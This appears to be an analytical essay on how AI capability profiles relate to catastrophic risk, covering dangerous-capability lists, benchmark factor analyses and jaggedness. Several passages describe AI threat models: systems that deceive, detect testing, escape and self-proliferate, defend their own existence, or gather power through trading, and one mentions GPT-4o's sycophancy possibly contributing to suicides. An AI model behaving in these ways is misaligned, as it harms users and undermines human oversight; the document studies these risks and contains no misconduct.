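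Carlsmith's first property can be met in several ways, since different sets of tasks could give a system enough power. The other two are the same for every route. He says his standard is weaker than human-level AI, superintelligence or AGI, and that many smaller systems working together can meet it. He therefore disagrees with Transformer, which grants that loss of control depends on AGI. If Carlsmith is right, a system could be weak at cooking, driving and judging parking spaces and still be a candidate for taking control. He also accepts that his list probably includes some systems that aren't very threatening.

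In 2023 a group from several AI companies, universities and policy institutes turned to what developers should test. Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023), in *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, were concerned with harms on the scale of tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. They listed nine dangerous capabilities:

| Capability | What it includes |
|---|---|
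| Cyber-offence | finding and exploiting software flaws, evading detection |
| Deception | building believable lies and keeping track of what to withhold |
| Persuasion and manipulation | shifting people's beliefs, getting them to act against their ethics |
| Political strategy | planning for influence among many actors |
| Weapons acquisition | getting hold of existing weapons or helping to build new ones |
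| Long-horizon planning | plans with many dependent steps, adapted when obstacles appear |
| AI development | building new AI systems or making existing ones more dangerous |
| Situational awareness | knowing that it is a model, and whether it is in testing or in use |
| Self-proliferation | escaping, earning money, renting computers and running other AI systems |

Shevlane and colleagues expected the riskiest scenarios to combine several of these abilities, but they set no thresholds and left it to later research to determine which combinations are worst. Some of the nine items are much broader than others. Self-proliferation itself requires several abilities, since a system that can escape but can't pay for computers won't spread far by legal means. The table leaves out generally useful abilities, such as browsing the internet and understanding text, although the team says these may matter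 too.

Their working rule is close to the "and" rule. Under it, developers should treat a model as highly dangerous if its capabilities would be sufficient for extreme harm, assuming that someone misuses it or that it pursues harmful aims of its own. They add that even well-resourced terrorist groups determined to cause extreme harm often fail. This suggests that the list of abilities required for such harm is long.

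Hendrycks and colleagues devised the ten-domain AGI score, one of the best-known aggregate scores, but they define dangerous types of AI by specific abilities rather than by that score. These types might arrive before or after AGI. A Pandemic AI can engineer and produce new pathogens able to cause a pandemic. A Cyberwarfare AI can design and execute sophisticated, multi-stage campaigns against critical infrastructure, such as energy grids. A Self-Sustaining AI can operate indefinitely on its own, acquire resources and defend its existence.

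These definitions name a finished result instead of the abilities needed to reach it, which makes them clear but narrow. An AI that designs a pathogen for a skilled biologist to grow would not be a Pandemic AI, because it doesn't make the pathogen itself, but a pandemic might still follow. An analyst who waited for a Pandemic AI would be watching only for cases in which the AI does everything.

*A Systematic Approach to AI Risk Analysis Through Cognitive Capabilities* proposes a routine for finding dangerous combinations of abilities. It is a forum post that its author describes as 30 to 60 minutes of work, published in case others could use it. The post divides what a task demands into knowledge, physical capabilities and cognitive capabilities, and focuses on the last. Analysts would list risks and, separately, 15 to 50 cognitive abilities. They would then go through combinations of these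 abilities and ask what harms each could enable, much as a security team asks what an attacker could do with a given set of tools.

Working from abilities to harms is meant to reduce confirmation bias, because an analyst who starts from a particular disaster tends to find the abilities they expected it to need. The drawback is the number of combinations, which is 32,767 for fifteen abilities and more than a quadrillion for fifty, even if each ability is simply present or absent. The author suggests starting with high-priority risks and using AI or crowds of volunteers to do the analysis. Limiting the search to sets of three would reduce the number to 455 for fifteen abilities and 19,600 for fifty. That seems feasible, though it would miss any harm that needs more than three.

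The post's division of tasks is harder to accept. The post claims that knowledge alone can't lead to risk, because information is inert unless someone can process it or act on it. That is true of information sitting in a library, but someone who already has the other abilities may lack only the knowledge. Transformer's malicious expert might be such a person, and a list of purely cognitive abilities would not show what the model had given him.

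### When nobody knows the full list

Listing the abilities a threat requires assumes that someone can identify them, and there are good reasons to doubt this. Carlsmith writes that he has yet to hear of a good capability threshold that is both necessary and sufficient for danger, and he suspects that none exists. He also notes that the power a given skill brings can shift dramatically as society and technology change. A level of hacking ability that opens most networks one year may open few of them after defenders have patched their systems. *Systematic Approach* admits that it is difficult to determine which abilities a dangerous task strictly needs.

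An incomplete list can still be useful. An analyst can rule out a pathway by identifying a single ability that the pathway requires and the system lacks. Model B can't carry out the attack alone because it fails on planning, and that would be true even if nobody had noticed that the attack also requires persuasion.

Partial knowledge does not help in the same way when the list of required abilities contains mistakes, and some mistakes are more serious than others. If an analyst leaves out a real requirement, a closed pathway looks open and the result is a false alarm. If he includes a requirement that the attack doesn't have, an open pathway looks closed. If he overlooks a whole pathway, the harm may look impossible when it isn't. The last two errors give false reassurance, and both are easy to make with AI because people tend to work out what an attack requires by imagining how a human would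 do it. A person breaking into a network plans carefully because he has limited time and doesn't want to be caught. An AI system that can be run as thousands of copies at little cost might succeed with poor plans and many attempts.

Proxy tasks like those in the safety case partly guard against this, because they test whether the system can do a step of the attack by any means and so don't depend on a theory of which mental abilities it requires. But a system can pass such a test only once it has the dangerous skill, and the *Systematic Approach* post proposes studying combinations so that people don't have to wait until then.

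A general score has the same problem, though it is harder to see. Inferring danger from an average also assumes a list of requirements, one in which every tested ability counts according to its weight and strength in one can make up for weakness in another. Analysts who do not know what a threat requires have reason to keep several competing lists and to distrust claims that a system is safe because it lacks one ability, but they have no reason to rely on the average instead.

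### When one ability seems to be enough

Transformer argues against long lists of abilities, remarking that a toddler with a gun can still be deadly. It says that damaging cyberattacks at scale do not require a general intelligence, and neither does helping a non-expert build a dirty bomb, a device that spreads radioactive material.

But the toddler is dangerous because other people have designed the gun, loaded it and left it within reach. The only ability still missing was the strength to pull the trigger. Similarly, the person building a dirty bomb supplies the motive, the materials and the physical work, and the model supplies technical advice. When one ability seems to be enough, it is often just the last one needed, which is consistent with the "and" rule.

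Some harms may require only one ability. Transformer also suggests that the extreme sycophancy of OpenAI's GPT-4o, its habit of flattering and agreeing with users, may have played a significant role in several suicides. If so, the harm required only emotionally persuasive conversation and a very large number of users. It involved no hacking, long-range planning or intention, so it falls outside most threat models that centre on an attacker.

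An AI acting alone is the harder case, because nobody else supplies the abilities it lacks. In Bostrom's account, such an AI uses some skills to gain others. *Superintelligence 8* gives the example of an AI that uses strong AI research skills to build its missing social skills. Morris and colleagues similarly regard spikes in coding and AI research as a possible sign of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. They note that even a model with few research ideas of its own could speed up the work, because writing and running the code for experiments is a major bottleneck.

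An analyst therefore has to consider the abilities a system could acquire as well as those it has, but the list still contains more than one ability. Hendrycks and colleagues reserve the name Recursive AI for a system that can conduct the entire cycle of AI research and development without human input. A system that excelled only at coding would still depend on people for research ideas, and those people could notice what it was doing. How reassuring this is depends on how quickly the system could gain the abilities it lacks.

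The comments under *Superintelligence 8* discuss whether a single ability could make an AI a threat. One reader imagines an AI that can only trade shares, but trades well enough to gather a significant part of the world's wealth, trillions of dollars or more. Another replies that governments would close the stock markets rather than tolerate this, and that buyers would have to turn up in person and sign on paper. A third is more worried about a shipping conglomerate run by AI, because it would know how to act in the physical world. The objection about closing the markets is the strongest, because a superhuman skill gives power only while other people don't block its use. To keep its winnings, the trading AI would also need to hide them or persuade people not to act against it.

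The post also reports Bostrom's view that some skill sets strong in only a few narrow areas would be enough to take over much of the accessible universe. This does not support the single-ability view, because Bostrom's claim concerns a wise and patient agent with no opponents, whereas an AI might have to get past billions of people trying to stop it.

### Filling a valley from outside

A weakness in a model may give little protection if people, tools or other AI systems can provide the missing ability. When Shevlane and colleagues drew up their list, they noted that the user can sometimes supply a capability, or get it from hired crowdworkers or another AI. Models A and B could also work as a pair, with A planning (score 75), B persuading (score 90) and either one hacking.

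GPT-6 Astra provides a well-documented case in which software alone filled a gap. The puzzle environments of ARC-AGI-3, as Buntz (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter*, explains, come without instructions, so an agent has to work out the rules and goals for itself. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* shows what lay behind the two scores that Astra got under different harnesses:

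| Harness | What it carries forward during a game | Score | Cost of the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | notes that the model chooses to keep | 62.7% | about $26,000 |
| Provider Adapter | the model's reasoning state, with long conversations compressed | 99.9% | about $19,000 |

Both runs used the same model, but they differed in how much of its own earlier thinking it could reuse. Under the standard harness, Astra lost anything it didn't write down, while the adapter lets the model "reuse prior work", according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*.

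The software around the model affected its score more than its reasoning effort did. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter and reasoning effort set to none, 34 points higher than with the standard harness at maximum effort. When Astra solved the same game in both harnesses at the same reasoning setting, the adapter runs used 49% fewer tokens (the units of text a model processes) and were about 3.66 times as fast.

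If a threat required the ability to master an unfamiliar environment at a level of 80, Astra would fall short in one harness and meet the requirement in the other. A capability profile that recorded only the standard result would show a shortfall that anyone with the right software could remove. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes the same effect in GPT-5.6 Sol to keeping its reasoning and compressing long conversations, both available to outside developers through the company's Responses API. With these settings, Sol solved all six levels of a game in which, according to OpenAI, no frontier model on the leaderboard had solved anything beyond the first.

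Comparisons between models can also mislead when the models are tested with different harnesses. TNW points out that the widely quoted comparison of Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8% used the adapter for Astra and the standard harness for Sol, and admits that its own launch coverage made this mistake. But even if the two settings tripled Sol's score, it would be only about 23%, so most of the difference between the two models is probably real.

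Substitution of this kind is a serious objection to any list that describes only the model. It is much less damaging to a list that covers everything taking part in the attack, including the model, its harness, its human partners and any other AI. The relevant level of each ability is the best that any member of this team can provide, minus whatever is lost when one member hands work to another. The "and" rule then applies to the team.

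Some gaps are also far easier to fill than others. Anyone can copy software that stores notes. A laboratory worker costs money and might go to the police, and a skilled planner willing to take part in a mass killing is presumably rare. Hendrycks and colleagues use the term "capability contortions" for strengths used to make up for weaknesses, such as a very long working memory used in place of permanent storage. They argue that this workaround is expensive and fails on tasks that need days or weeks of accumulated context. Astra's near-perfect score suggests that developers have become better at such workarounds since that paper appeared in 2025, but a puzzle game is much shorter than a campaign against a power grid.

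How much a model's weakness in one ability should reassure an analyst depends on how hard it would be for the particular attacker to make up for it. It would be sensible to test models with the best tools and partners that attacker could realistically get, and to record which of them made up for the weakness.

### A rising floor as the warning

Morris and colleagues observe that the leading companies' safety frameworks concentrate on detecting spikes in particular dangerous capabilities. They treat a rising capability floor as an early warning and propose tracking it along with the spikes.

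Under the two rules, a pathway is open to any system whose floor is higher than the pathway's highest threshold, whatever abilities the pathway requires, provided that the tests covered them. Morris and colleagues don't mention this advantage of the floor. In the invented example, a system that scored at least 80 on everything would meet the requirements, and an analyst could know this without seeing the list. The floor is therefore useful when an analyst doesn't know which abilities a pathway requires, which is when lists are weakest.

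A low floor doesn't show that a model lacks the abilities a threat requires. Model A meets every requirement with a floor of 20, while model B has a floor of 40 and doesn't. Morris and colleagues accept that anyone who tracked only the floor could be taken by surprise. Their example is an unexpected jump in the automated discovery of software flaws, which could compromise power grids or banks before defenders catch up.

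They contrast the reassuring case of the specialist that needs people to bridge its gaps with a more worrying one, the "Golem Problem", named after the clay servant of Jewish legend. Such an AI has superhuman ability in a narrow field, such as coding, but lacks the common sense to use it safely. It might achieve a narrowly defined objective it was given without anticipating the consequences.

The "and" rule sets only minimum levels, so it misses cases like the golem, where the harm requires an ability to be *below* a certain level. If the conditions were coding of at least 80 and awareness of context under 40, a system that met both would become safer by improving its awareness from 30 to 60. Model A is a golem as well as a possible attacker if awareness of context is among its seven scores of 20. Shevlane and colleagues deliberately left harms from incompetence out of their scope, so their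 list contains only things a model can do. A list meant to cover accidents would also need maximum levels.

Morris and colleagues doubt that a model with a floor at the Emerging level can do much damage, because any large effect probably takes some minimum of memory or planning. Their reason amounts to a short capability conjunction, with two items that nearly every pathway shares. If they are right, an analyst would learn more by tracking memory and planning directly than by tracking the floor, which might be low because of an irrelevant weakness such as poor image recognition. They leave open whether a model with a floor at the next level, Competent, could bring dangers that people had expected only later if it had spikes in the wrong abilities.

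Morris and colleagues present their views as their own, not as Google DeepMind policy. The argument is not yet based on measurements. If planning, hacking and persuasion improve together from one model to the next, profiles like A's and B's will be rare, and the floor or even the average will give roughly the same warning as a list. If they improve unevenly, the general scores will fail as they do in the example.

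## Statistical studies: do test scores reflect one ability or several?

Researchers can check whether abilities improve together by collecting many models' scores on many tests and looking at how the scores vary. Psychologists have studied people this way since 1904, when Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on very different ones. He proposed a single "general intelligence", or *g*, to explain this. The newer studies analyze language models' benchmark scores in the same way to find out how many underlying abilities explain them.

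### Components and factors

A correlation is a number between −1 and 1. Two tests have a correlation of 1 when models' results on them rise together perfectly, and 0 when a model's result on one doesn't help predict its result on the other. A rank correlation uses only each test's ordering of the models, which avoids the problem of unequal units.

Principal component analysis looks for the weighted sum of test scores that captures as much as possible of the variance, the spread among the models. That sum is the first component. The second captures as much as possible of the spread that remains, and so on. If every pair among *K* tests has the same correlation *r*, the first component's share of the variance is

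[1 + (K − 1) × r] / K

If twelve tests all correlate with one another at 0.79, the first component explains 81% of the variance. Even if the tests are uncorrelated, it explains 50% when there are two of them and 20% when there are five. So a first component that explains 90% of the variance mostly reflects high correlations, and the figure means less when there are few tests.

Factor analysis starts from an assumption about where the scores come from. For test *j*:

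scoreⱼ = λⱼ₁f₁ + … + λⱼₖfₖ + eⱼ

The *f*s are hidden abilities, called factors, that several tests share. Each loading λ measures how strongly the test depends on a factor, and *e* is the part specific to that test, such as the effect of odd wording. Analysts often state a factor's size as a share of the shared variance alone, leaving out the *e* terms, so 75% in a factor analysis does not mean the same as 75% in a component analysis.

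Researchers then have to decide how many factors are real. Parallel analysis generates random data with the same number of models and tests, and keeps only the factors that explain more variance than factors from random data usually do. An older method, Kaiser's rule, keeps any factor that explains more variance than a single test does. The two methods can give different answers for the same scores.

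### How the Epoch index puts everything on one scale

The Epoch Capabilities Index assumes that test scores reflect a single ability. Epoch AI builds it from 41 benchmarks, but few models have results on most of them, because the early benchmarks are too easy for current systems and the recent ones did not exist when the early models came out. Epoch AI therefore uses models tested on several benchmarks to work out how hard the benchmarks are relative to one another.

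The method resembles one that psychologists use for exams. Each model has an ability θ and each benchmark a difficulty *d*. In simplified form:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − d))

A model whose ability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50% on it. Suppose Model P scores 73% on benchmark X and 27% on benchmark Y. By the formula, its ability is one unit above X's difficulty and one unit below Y's, so Y is two units harder than X. If Model Q has taken only X and Model R only Y, and both scored 50%, then R's ability must be two units higher than Q's, even though they took different tests. The full method also lets benchmarks differ in how sharply they separate strong models from weak ones. The published scale puts Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

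The formula also predicts results on tests that a model has not taken, such as a score of 88% for R on X. If Y is a mathematics test and X a hacking test, R's place on the index implies that R is good at hacking, although nobody has measured this. That inference is sound only if the same ability determines performance on both tests.

### The evidence for one dimension

Several recent papers build on a 2024 study by David Ilić and Gilles Gignac, who examined 591 models on twelve tests. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) gives the average correlation between those tests as 0.73. Ilić and Gignac's general factor had a correlation of about 0.6 with the models' parameter counts (the number of adjustable values in each model). *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) likewise reports one general factor across 156 models and ten benchmarks.

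Epoch AI compared pairs of benchmarks that had at least five models in common, drawing on 17 benchmarks (15 by another count it gives). The median rank correlation was 0.73 overall, 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as two coding tests, and 0.68 for pairs in different categories. (One paragraph of its write-up swaps the last two figures, evidently by mistake.) So a model's rank on a mathematics test predicts its rank on a coding test nearly as well as it predicts its rank on another mathematics test. Epoch cites this agreement as its reason for building a single index.

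Zhu provides the strongest evidence for a single dimension among recent models, using a public leaderboard as it stood on 6 July 2026. He treated each model at each reasoning setting as a separate test-taker. Of the 421 test-takers with enough scores, the main analysis used the 96 that had results on all twelve benchmarks. Every pair of benchmarks was positively correlated, with an average correlation of 0.79, and the first component explained 79.4% of the variance. Parallel analysis, which compares each component's eigenvalue with that from random data, kept only one factor. The first eigenvalue was 9.53, compared with 1.79 for random data, and the second was 0.91, compared with 1.57.

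Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, got a higher figure from a much smaller sample. He collected published scores for 39 models released between 2019 and 2025. Among the 19 models with results on all five of his core benchmarks, the first component explained 90% of the variance, compared with the 40% to 60% that is typical in tests of people. He also reports that all 28 correlations between pairs of benchmarks are positive. Eight benchmarks do have 28 pairs, but one passage gives that count for a list of six, which have only 15. All the correlations in both sets are positive, but the lowest among the eight is 0.42, while among the six the correlation between a coding test and a hard general-knowledge test is 0.04, which is almost no relationship.

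### The evidence for more

Other researchers find several factors. Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) found three in the scores of 29 models on 27 tasks. Maimon, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *From Benchmarks to Skills*, found eight in the scores of 60 models on 44 tasks. The eight include understanding long documents, following instructions and graduate-level reasoning. They show that two models with almost the same rating from human voters, 1322 and 1316, have clearly different profiles across these factors.

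Part of the disagreement comes from the rules for counting factors. Maimon and colleagues used Kaiser's rule and required the factors to cover 85% of the variance, which is looser than parallel analysis, and they say that eight is not the uniquely correct number. But the rule can't be the whole explanation, because Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, used parallel analysis and still kept five factors. He analyzed scores from 4,395 openly available models on 19 kinds of question from a single benchmark of hard reasoning tasks. Correlations between the tasks averaged 0.64, but ranged from 0.93 for two that both involve looking things up in lists to 0.11 for one about sports and one about who is lying. With thousands of models, parallel analysis can detect small factors that it would miss with 96.

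Even so, one of Kearns's factors accounted for 72% of the shared variance. He suspected that it largely reflected model size. When he removed the effect of parameter count from the scores, the average correlation fell from 0.64 to 0.48. He then built a model in which size influences several abilities and each ability affects the scores along an S-shaped curve. In that model, the dominant factor disappeared, and three factors accounted for 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variance.

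Kearns credits this to separating a model's size from its abilities. But in his own comparison, a version that used the S-shaped curve without accounting for size split the variance in nearly the same way (41%, 37% and 14%). The change of curve, which amounts to changing the units of the scores, seems to have broken up the dominant factor. When Zhu made a similar change to his own data, the first factor's share rose from 74.5% to 91.8%. The size of the general factor therefore depends partly on the choice of units, which Lewis complains about in benchmark scores generally.

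Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* found that the first component of the data behind the index accounted for about half the variance, and that every benchmark contributed to it positively. The second component needs some caution, because it was only just larger than chance would produce and the analysts filled in missing scores from the results of similar models. It gave positive weight to tests of computer use and office tasks, and negative weight to tests of video, visual prediction and very hard mathematics. The five models that scored highest on it were all versions of Claude, hence the "Claudiness" in the title, and the five that scored lowest were all from OpenAI.

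Krakauer claims that generality is now declining. In a set of four benchmarks, the first component's share of the variance peaked at 92% among models from early 2023 to early 2024, then fell to 64% among those released from September 2024, when models that reason at length before answering appeared. The second figure comes from only four models. No second component passed his random-permutation test in the seven analyses with enough data to run it. The decline from 92% to 77% on the five core benchmarks is better supported, but each of those figures comes from only seven models.

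After he removes the first component, seven of the ten correlations between the remaining scores are negative, and the average of all ten is −0.24. He reads this as a sign that gains in one ability come at the expense of another, but removing the component would produce most of this pattern anyway. His tests have nearly equal weights in the first component, so removing it makes each model's remaining scores sum to about zero. The average correlation between *K* tests must then be close to −1/(K − 1), which is −0.25 for his five tests. The remaining scores can still show which tests vary together. Competition mathematics correlates with graduate-level science (0.59), and school arithmetic with coding (0.53).

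Zhu instead tested whether several factors predict a model's score on a benchmark better than one number does. He predicted scores on each of twelve benchmarks from scores on the other eleven. For the four benchmarks that imitate paid work, such as handling banking requests, a simple average of the other scores explained 77.1% of the variation, and three factors explained 80.8%. The gain is small but unlikely to be due to chance. It appeared with two simple linear prediction methods and reversed with two more flexible ones, which fitted the data worse. The three factors also improved predictions for the other eight benchmarks, so the gain does not show that paid work draws on a separate ability.

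Most of these results fit a single large dimension and some smaller ones. The size of the smaller dimensions is a poor guide to their importance for risk analysis, because a component's share of the variance measures how much models differ along it, not how much the difference would help an attacker. Epoch's second component explains little of the variance, but the tests at its positive end involve operating computers over many steps, which an AI system would have to do in most cyberattacks.

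### Putting people on the scale

Apart from a small human comparison by Haznitrama and colleagues, these studies compare models only with other models, so they provide little evidence about jaggedness, which is a departure from the human pattern. Suppose every model did better at graduate chemistry than at judging parking spaces, and better models were simply better at both. One dimension would explain all the differences between models, but every model would still be jagged. A single score would correctly predict all of a model's abilities, provided nobody translated it into a human level such as "as capable as a graduate".

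In August 2026 a group of analysts rebuilt the Epoch index to include people as well as models, with nine human tiers ranging from the average person to a committee of experts in the relevant field. A single scale couldn't describe all the test-takers, because most people get nearly everything right on abstract visual puzzles and do little better than guessing on graduate-level science questions, while many models do the reverse. The analysts therefore estimated four abilities for each test-taker and named them after the benchmarks that depend almost entirely on one ability.

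| Axis | Benchmarks that define it | Leading models, late August 2026 | Projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluid intelligence | abstract puzzles (ARC-AGI-1 and 2) and a visual prediction test | probably above the average person, below experts | level with a domain expert by spring 2027, past top performers by mid-2028 |
| Scientific knowledge and reasoning | weapons-related chemistry and biology, GPQA science questions, FrontierMath | above every human tier | none needed |
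| Agentic capabilities | long tasks, such as remote freelance jobs and software repairs | about level with a skilled generalist | past a committee of experts by mid-2027 |
| Legacy question answering | older reading and knowledge tests | unknown | none |

The best model outscores experts by a wide margin on science questions. On multiple-choice questions about chemistry relevant to weapons, domain experts got 43% right and the best model got 81%. The scores were 61% and 88% on the biology questions, and 81% and 95% on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. The analysts doubt that this shows skill at doing science. Every model on this axis since 2023 has scored above the human baselines, which suggests that the tests mostly reward breadth of recall. No scientist knows a whole field, and a skilled generalist got 22% on GPQA Diamond, where guessing gives 25%. The axis measures what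 a model could tell someone planning a biological attack, but it is only weak evidence of what the model could do.

The four-axis model predicted scores left out of the fitting far better than a one-axis model did, by about 1,000 points on a measure of predictive accuracy, with an uncertainty of 33. For scale, the two extra assumptions described below improved the four-axis model by about 107 points. Some of the 1,000-point gain probably comes from including people in the data, because some puzzles are easy for people and hard for models, other tests are the reverse, and no single ranking can fit both. The result is therefore good evidence that people and models differ along more than one dimension, but weaker evidence that the models differ from each other in four ways.

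The data are also sparse, with scores for only 6% of the possible combinations of test-taker and benchmark, and about six scores for a typical test-taker. When the analysts ran the model on the scores alone, repeated runs produced different axes, so they added two assumptions. One is that an expert is at least as good as a generalist on every ability. The other is that each new release in a family of AI models probably improves on the previous one, by more when the two are further apart in time. The second assumption seems to build in some of the shared improvement one would like to test for.

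Even then, four of the ten runs placed the human tiers differently, with leading models still below the average person on fluid intelligence and about to pass every human tier on agentic tasks. In all ten runs, the human lead on the legacy axis is only over models from mid-2024 or earlier, because nobody has run that axis's purest tests on any frontier model.

How the model combines abilities matters for the "and" rule for threats. The model uses a compensatory formula, which adds up a test-taker's abilities and then converts the total into an expected score. Suppose a task draws equally on three skills, and a system would succeed 90% of the time if the task needed only the first skill, 90% if it needed only the second, and 10% if it needed only the third. Adding the skills on the scale the formula uses gives an overall success rate of 90%, because one of the strong skills offsets the weak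 one. A non-compensatory formula that multiplies the three rates gives 8%.

The analysts tried the non-compensatory formula, but it failed to converge, meaning that repeated runs did not settle on an answer. A halfway version converged only under heavy constraints and made worse predictions. These results don't show that abilities compensate for one another in practice, because a formula with more to estimate from each score is harder to fit when 94% of the scores are missing, even if it is true. Most benchmarks are also collections of separate questions, so a model with a weakness loses some questions and keeps the rest, and its total declines gradually, as the additive formula predicts. An attack is more like one long question with many steps, so a weakness at one step can make the whole attempt fail.

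### Why high correlations settle little about risk

Even an average correlation of 0.79 leaves a good deal open about any particular threat, partly because the models in these studies come from different years. Suppose two abilities have nothing to do with each other except that both improve over time. If release date gives each a spread of *T* and everything else gives each a spread of *S*, their correlation is

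T² / (T² + S²)

With *T* at 30 points and *S* at 10, the correlation is 0.90, but among models released in the same week it would be zero. Epoch AI warns that its correlations have this problem. One of its measures includes models from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025), and almost any test would rank those two in the same order.

Krakauer and Zhu both tried to remove the effect of date. In Krakauer's 19 models, the average correlation fell from 0.82 to 0.71 and the first component's share fell from 90% to 77%. In Zhu's 96 models, the first factor's share of the shared variance fell from 74.5% to 59.6%, although the margin of error runs from a small rise to a 33-point drop. So date explains some of the agreement but apparently not most of it. Zhu points out that the adjustment also removes real progress, since later models have newer data and better training.

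An analyst forecasting when models in general will reach some level can use the raw correlation, because the forecast is about change over time. But deciding which of two models released this month is more dangerous requires the correlation among models released around the same time, which is lower.

The choice of tests also raises the agreement. Zhu left out the leaderboard's only benchmark with images because requiring it would have cut his 96 models to 66 at most. That is a good reason, but the omission removed the kind of task on which GPT-6 Astra is weakest. Haznitrama and colleagues make a similar point about their own general factor. They gave ten models three tests that psychologists use to diagnose problems with reasoning, working memory and mental flexibility. In one, the test-taker opens boxes to find hidden tokens without checking the same box needlessly. Eleven people scored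 0.98 out of 1 when they could see a record of their earlier moves. Several models with the same kind of record scored close to zero on a harder version that used images. Results on the three tests still correlated positively with the usual benchmarks, but those benchmarks did not reveal this failure. General indices also leave out most of the abilities that matter for catastrophic threats, so their high correlations do not cover those abilities.

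Even when two abilities are strongly correlated, many models can be strong in one but not the other, which matters when a threat requires a high level of both. Suppose two abilities have a correlation of 0.7 across a large group of models, scores are normally distributed, and a threat requires a model in the top tenth on both. About 47% of the models in the top tenth on the first ability would also be in the top tenth on the second, compared with 10% if the abilities were unrelated. The correlation is a reason for concern because it makes models with both abilities much more common. But an analyst who assumed that every model in the top tenth on the first ability was also in the top tenth on the second would be wrong about more than half of them.

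### Deep or contingent

The benchmark data can't establish why the scores move together, and the cause affects whether they will continue to. Epoch AI sets out two explanations. In a "deep" world, a single underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated. Developers can only improve a model by raising that ability, which makes the model better at everything. In a "contingent" world, there are many separate abilities, and improving each takes separate work. Scores still rise together because customers want models that can do many things, so developers work on all of the abilities.

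Benchmark tables would look nearly the same whether AI systems had one general ability or several separate ones, and the history of AI has examples of both. AlphaGo was superhuman at Go and could do nothing else. Later, language models that had only learnt to predict the next word of ordinary web text overtook specialised programs on many language tasks at once.

Epoch regards the "Claudiness" component as slight evidence for the contingent world. Anthropic focused on making its models good at agentic coding, and they did not become exceptional at advanced mathematics, where it did not invest similarly. Epoch sees stronger evidence in developers' heavy spending on specialised training material, such as practice environments for particular industries. If improving general ability also improved all the specialised ones, much of this spending would be unnecessary. But practice in one industry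 may also improve performance in many others, in which case the spending would fit the deep world too.

Epoch suggests testing the question with an unusual benchmark that no model has seen in training and checking whether the scores still follow general ability. This is difficult because outsiders don't know what the models saw. The tests by Haznitrama and colleagues come close to this, but their results are mixed, with a positive correlation and some striking failures, and don't clearly favour either possibility. The tests are also adapted from famous ones, so the training data probably includes descriptions of them.

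Risk analysts would need different methods in the two worlds. In a deep world, their main task is to find out how hard each step of an attack is on the common scale, and a rise in the index would be a fair warning for any threat. In a contingent world, a dangerous ability might stay low for years because no customer pays for it, or rise suddenly because one developer decided to train for it, with hardly any change in the index. Some dangerous abilities would also come as by-products of useful ones. Customers want help finding flaws in software so they can fix them, and attackers can use the same ability. Hardly any customers want help culturing a pathogen, although drug research may need similar skills.

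### Will the unevenness last?

The dispute over how long jaggedness will last comes from the same disagreement about causes. The contingent explanation supports Toner's doubt that jaggedness will simply go away. If developers have to pay for every gain, they will first close the gaps that customers care about and that are cheap to close.

How easily a model can be trained in an ability depends largely on whether success is easy to check. Much recent training has a model attempt a task many times and reinforces the attempts that succeed. A computer can easily check a proof or run a program, so models can get plenty of practice in mathematics and coding. It is much harder to grade a model on whether it judged a stranger's intentions correctly or made a good six-month plan. These abilities could lag for a long time even if nothing in principle prevents models from acquiring them.

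Other weaknesses come from the form in which a model receives information, and these may be easier to remove. On the box-searching test, GPT-5 scored 0.63 with images and 0.99 when Haznitrama and colleagues added text. The text contained nothing new about the boxes, but it made the same facts easier to reason about. A weakness like this may disappear when a developer improves how the model reads images, and an attacker who can describe the scene in words may be able to get around it sooner.

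People who expect jaggedness to disappear mainly argue that AI systems will do the research to fix their own weaknesses. The contingent explanation doesn't refute this. If each ability has to be improved separately, automated researchers could make that work less expensive, and they could build practice environments for hundreds of skills that no human team has had time for. The argument would be easier to make if test scores reflect one underlying ability, since the researchers would only have to improve that one.

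The argument has two problems, though. First, research needs computing power to run experiments and a way to measure whether a new method has worked. Automated researchers would still need both, and they would also make slower progress on abilities where success is hard to check. Second, their own abilities would be uneven. They would probably make the fastest progress on weaknesses that resemble coding problems, so unevenness could grow for a time before it shrank. The main disagreement is over how long that period would last, and neither side has evidence that settles it.

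The four-axis model roughly shows where the present trend leads if automated researchers don't do most of the work. If its majority forecast is right, the models that were already ahead of every human tier on science questions will pass expert committees on long tasks in 2027 and top performers on abstract puzzles in 2028, so the gaps would close a year or more apart. The analysts extended recent progress in a straight line to get these dates, and the wider margins of error stretch by several more years, so the forecast supports the order better than the dates. Epoch AI expects abilities to keep improving quite generally, but only while growth and investment let developers keep paying to improve all of them. If the money ran short, developers would presumably cut funding for the least profitable abilities first, and the models would become more uneven again.

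## Content checks: dangerous abilities that general indices do not test

Developers work hardest on the abilities customers pay for, and the people who build general indices mostly test those abilities. Epoch AI looks for benchmarks that are "diverse, economically valuable, unsaturated, and widely used". These criteria suit a general index, but few tests of dangerous abilities meet them all.

### What four widely quoted measures contain

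The Epoch Capabilities Index had grown from 41 benchmarks to 59 by September 2026. Most of those listed in Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* cover mathematics, coding, puzzles, office work, or reading and general knowledge. Only two are dedicated hacking tests. Cybench has 40 exercises in which a model tries to break into a practice system, and in ExploitBench, models try to turn 41 known flaws in a JavaScript engine into working attacks.

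The strongest models already score at or near the maximum on both tests, so further progress in hacking can hardly raise either score. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) found that Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model with unusual hacking skill, essentially saturates Cybench, and OpenAI reports 100% for Astra on ExploitBench. A model also needs results on only four of the 59 benchmarks to be included in the index, and none of the four has to be a hacking test.

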